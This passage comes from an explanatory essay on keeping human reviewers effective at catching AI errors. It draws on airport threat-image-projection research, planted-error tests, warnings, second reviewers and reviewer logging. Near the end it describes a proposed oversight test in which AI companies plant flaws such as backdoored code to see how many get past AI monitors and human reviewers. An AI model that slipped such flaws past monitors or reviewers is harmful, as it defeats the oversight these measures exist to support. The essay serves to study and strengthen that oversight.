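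Forcing also takes time. Adding a 30-second wait to each six-minute review reduces the number of outputs the eight reviewers can check from 400 to 369. If the wait reduced false acceptance by a quarter, as forcing did for the choice of ingredient, about 15 errors would pass with random selection, the same as without the wait. The wait would help more if reviewers used it to open the underlying records.

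The school authority could sensibly show reviewers the pupil's record and marks first, then ask for their own prediction, then reveal the model's. The explanation could come last and only on request, perhaps with arguments for and against the prediction. None of these experiments tested that whole sequence. Buçinca and colleagues' participants also answered only 12 scored questions per design. After hundreds of files, a reviewer might enter "pass" as their own prediction out of habit.

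### Planted errors

To measure false acceptance directly, a team needs outputs that it knows are wrong. Airports do the equivalent with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added picture. The system also records each screener's responses, and US regulators planned to use these records to judge security teams, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

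Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Some images are much easier than others, so the researchers wanted to know how many a screener must see before the score mostly reflects skill. On average, a screener had to see 125 in half a year for the score to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Those levels took 214 and 481 planted threats respectively, and the average screener saw 345.

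The scores also predicted performance with real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, auditors tried to take prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item.

The airport planted threats in 2.9% of images. At that rate, a team reviewing 600 outputs a day would see about 17 planted errors, or roughly two per reviewer. Each reviewer would need about 44 weeks to see 481 planted errors, if the luggage figures apply at all. The whole team would see about 170 in two weeks, enough to estimate its overall catch rate to within about 7 percentage points.

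Planted errors also make errors seem more common, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect. If a model is wrong once in 200 outputs, 600 outputs contain three errors, and planting 17 more raises the share of errors from 0.5% to about 3%. Planted errors also give reviewers feedback, which real errors seldom do. But reviewers may reject more correct outputs, because errors now seem about six times as common as they are.

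People can do well on a planted-error test by learning to recognise the planted errors. Baggage screeners have reported spotting some threats because the pictures looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 such pictures. In about one in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other objects, which made it easier to find. Without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Uncluttered bags distorted the results much more, and leaving them out lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. Buser and colleagues add that screeners may learn to recognise images they have seen repeatedly.

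Planted AI errors could also be unrealistically easy to spot. If someone changes a prediction from "pass" to "fail" but leaves the explanation unchanged, reviewers will notice the contradiction without checking anything. Real errors discovered later make better tests because they come with the explanation the model actually wrote. Errors can also consist of missing information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in academic papers, some of them by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* warns that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

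A team should also track false rejections, as *EduPanel* (2026) did with experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, but only 29% of the smallest ones, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, so noticing an error did not always affect the decision.

A planted error that a reviewer misses must never reach a real pupil, so the software has to withdraw every planted output after the review. The team also needs some tests that reviewers can't distinguish from ordinary work, even afterwards. Airport screeners may assume that a bag is safe once they learn it contains no planted threat, which is one reason airports still need covert tests with real objects.

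*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which AI companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. Companies should report the human reviewers' catch rate separately. If the monitors catch 90% of flaws and the reviewers catch half of the rest, the combined rate is 95%. That figure alone doesn't show how little protection the reviewers would provide if the monitors failed.

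### Warnings and second reviewers

Warning reviewers that the system makes errors takes almost no effort. In *Check the box!*, 93 people, mostly students, selected applicants for two jobs with the help of an AI dashboard that contained deliberate errors. Some read a warning that the dashboard might make errors and that they should verify its assessments. In the first task, these participants opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 for those who read no warning. They did not choose significantly more of the suitable applicants in either task, but they rated their own decisions more highly. The tasks left little room for improvement, because every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. Reminding people that they were legally responsible for the decision did not significantly increase checking.

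A specific warning such as "This model has not seen this term's marks" might work better than "errors may occur", because the reviewer then knows what to check.

Adding a second reviewer takes much more time. If two people review an output independently and either can reject it, and each has a false acceptance rate of 0.27, the pair's rate is 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.073. But the eight reviewers would then have time for only 200 outputs. If those were chosen at random, about 21 errors would pass, compared with about 15 if one person reviewed each of 400 outputs. A second review therefore makes sense mainly for a small number of outputs where an error would do serious harm.

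The two reviewers are also unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose 20% of the errors can't be detected from the available records, and each reviewer misses 8.75% of the rest. One reviewer still has a false acceptance rate of 27%, but adding a second reviewer lowers it only to about 21%. *Check the box!* cites a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Those crews decided together, and a second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict could be influenced in the same way. It would be better to hide both that verdict and the model's explanation until the second reviewer has decided.

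The second reviewer could also be an AI, since *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different language models tend to catch different errors. But that reviewer's verdict would also be machine advice, so people should form their own view before they see it.

### Monitoring reviewers

Review times and page logs can show when checking has stopped. A reviewer who accepts a file after ten seconds, without opening the marks, has not checked it. In *Check the box!*, participants who opened more detailed pages tended to make better choices, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.34 in the two tasks. Correlations this weak reveal little about any one person. Experienced reviewers may also be fast because they know where to look.

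The main objection is that recording how long employees spend on each file and which pages they open is workplace surveillance. It can add to the stress of the job, and managers may turn a log meant to reveal skipped checks into a speed target. Reviewers can also defeat the log by opening the marks without reading them. Planted errors raise the same concern, especially at airports that reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

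This objection is strongest when managers use the data to judge individuals. Judging individuals also requires the most data. A team can learn a good deal from figures without names. If the median review time falls from six minutes in the morning to four in the afternoon, a manager can shorten the afternoon queue without knowing who sped up. Staff should know what the system records and who can see it.

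*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking outputs instead of people. For each AI-generated output, a company would record what kind of human review it had, what defects it contained and whether anyone found them during the review or only later. This method would miss defects that nobody ever finds, and the paper rates its feasibility as low to moderate. The school authority could use it more easily, because the end-of-year results will show which predictions were wrong.
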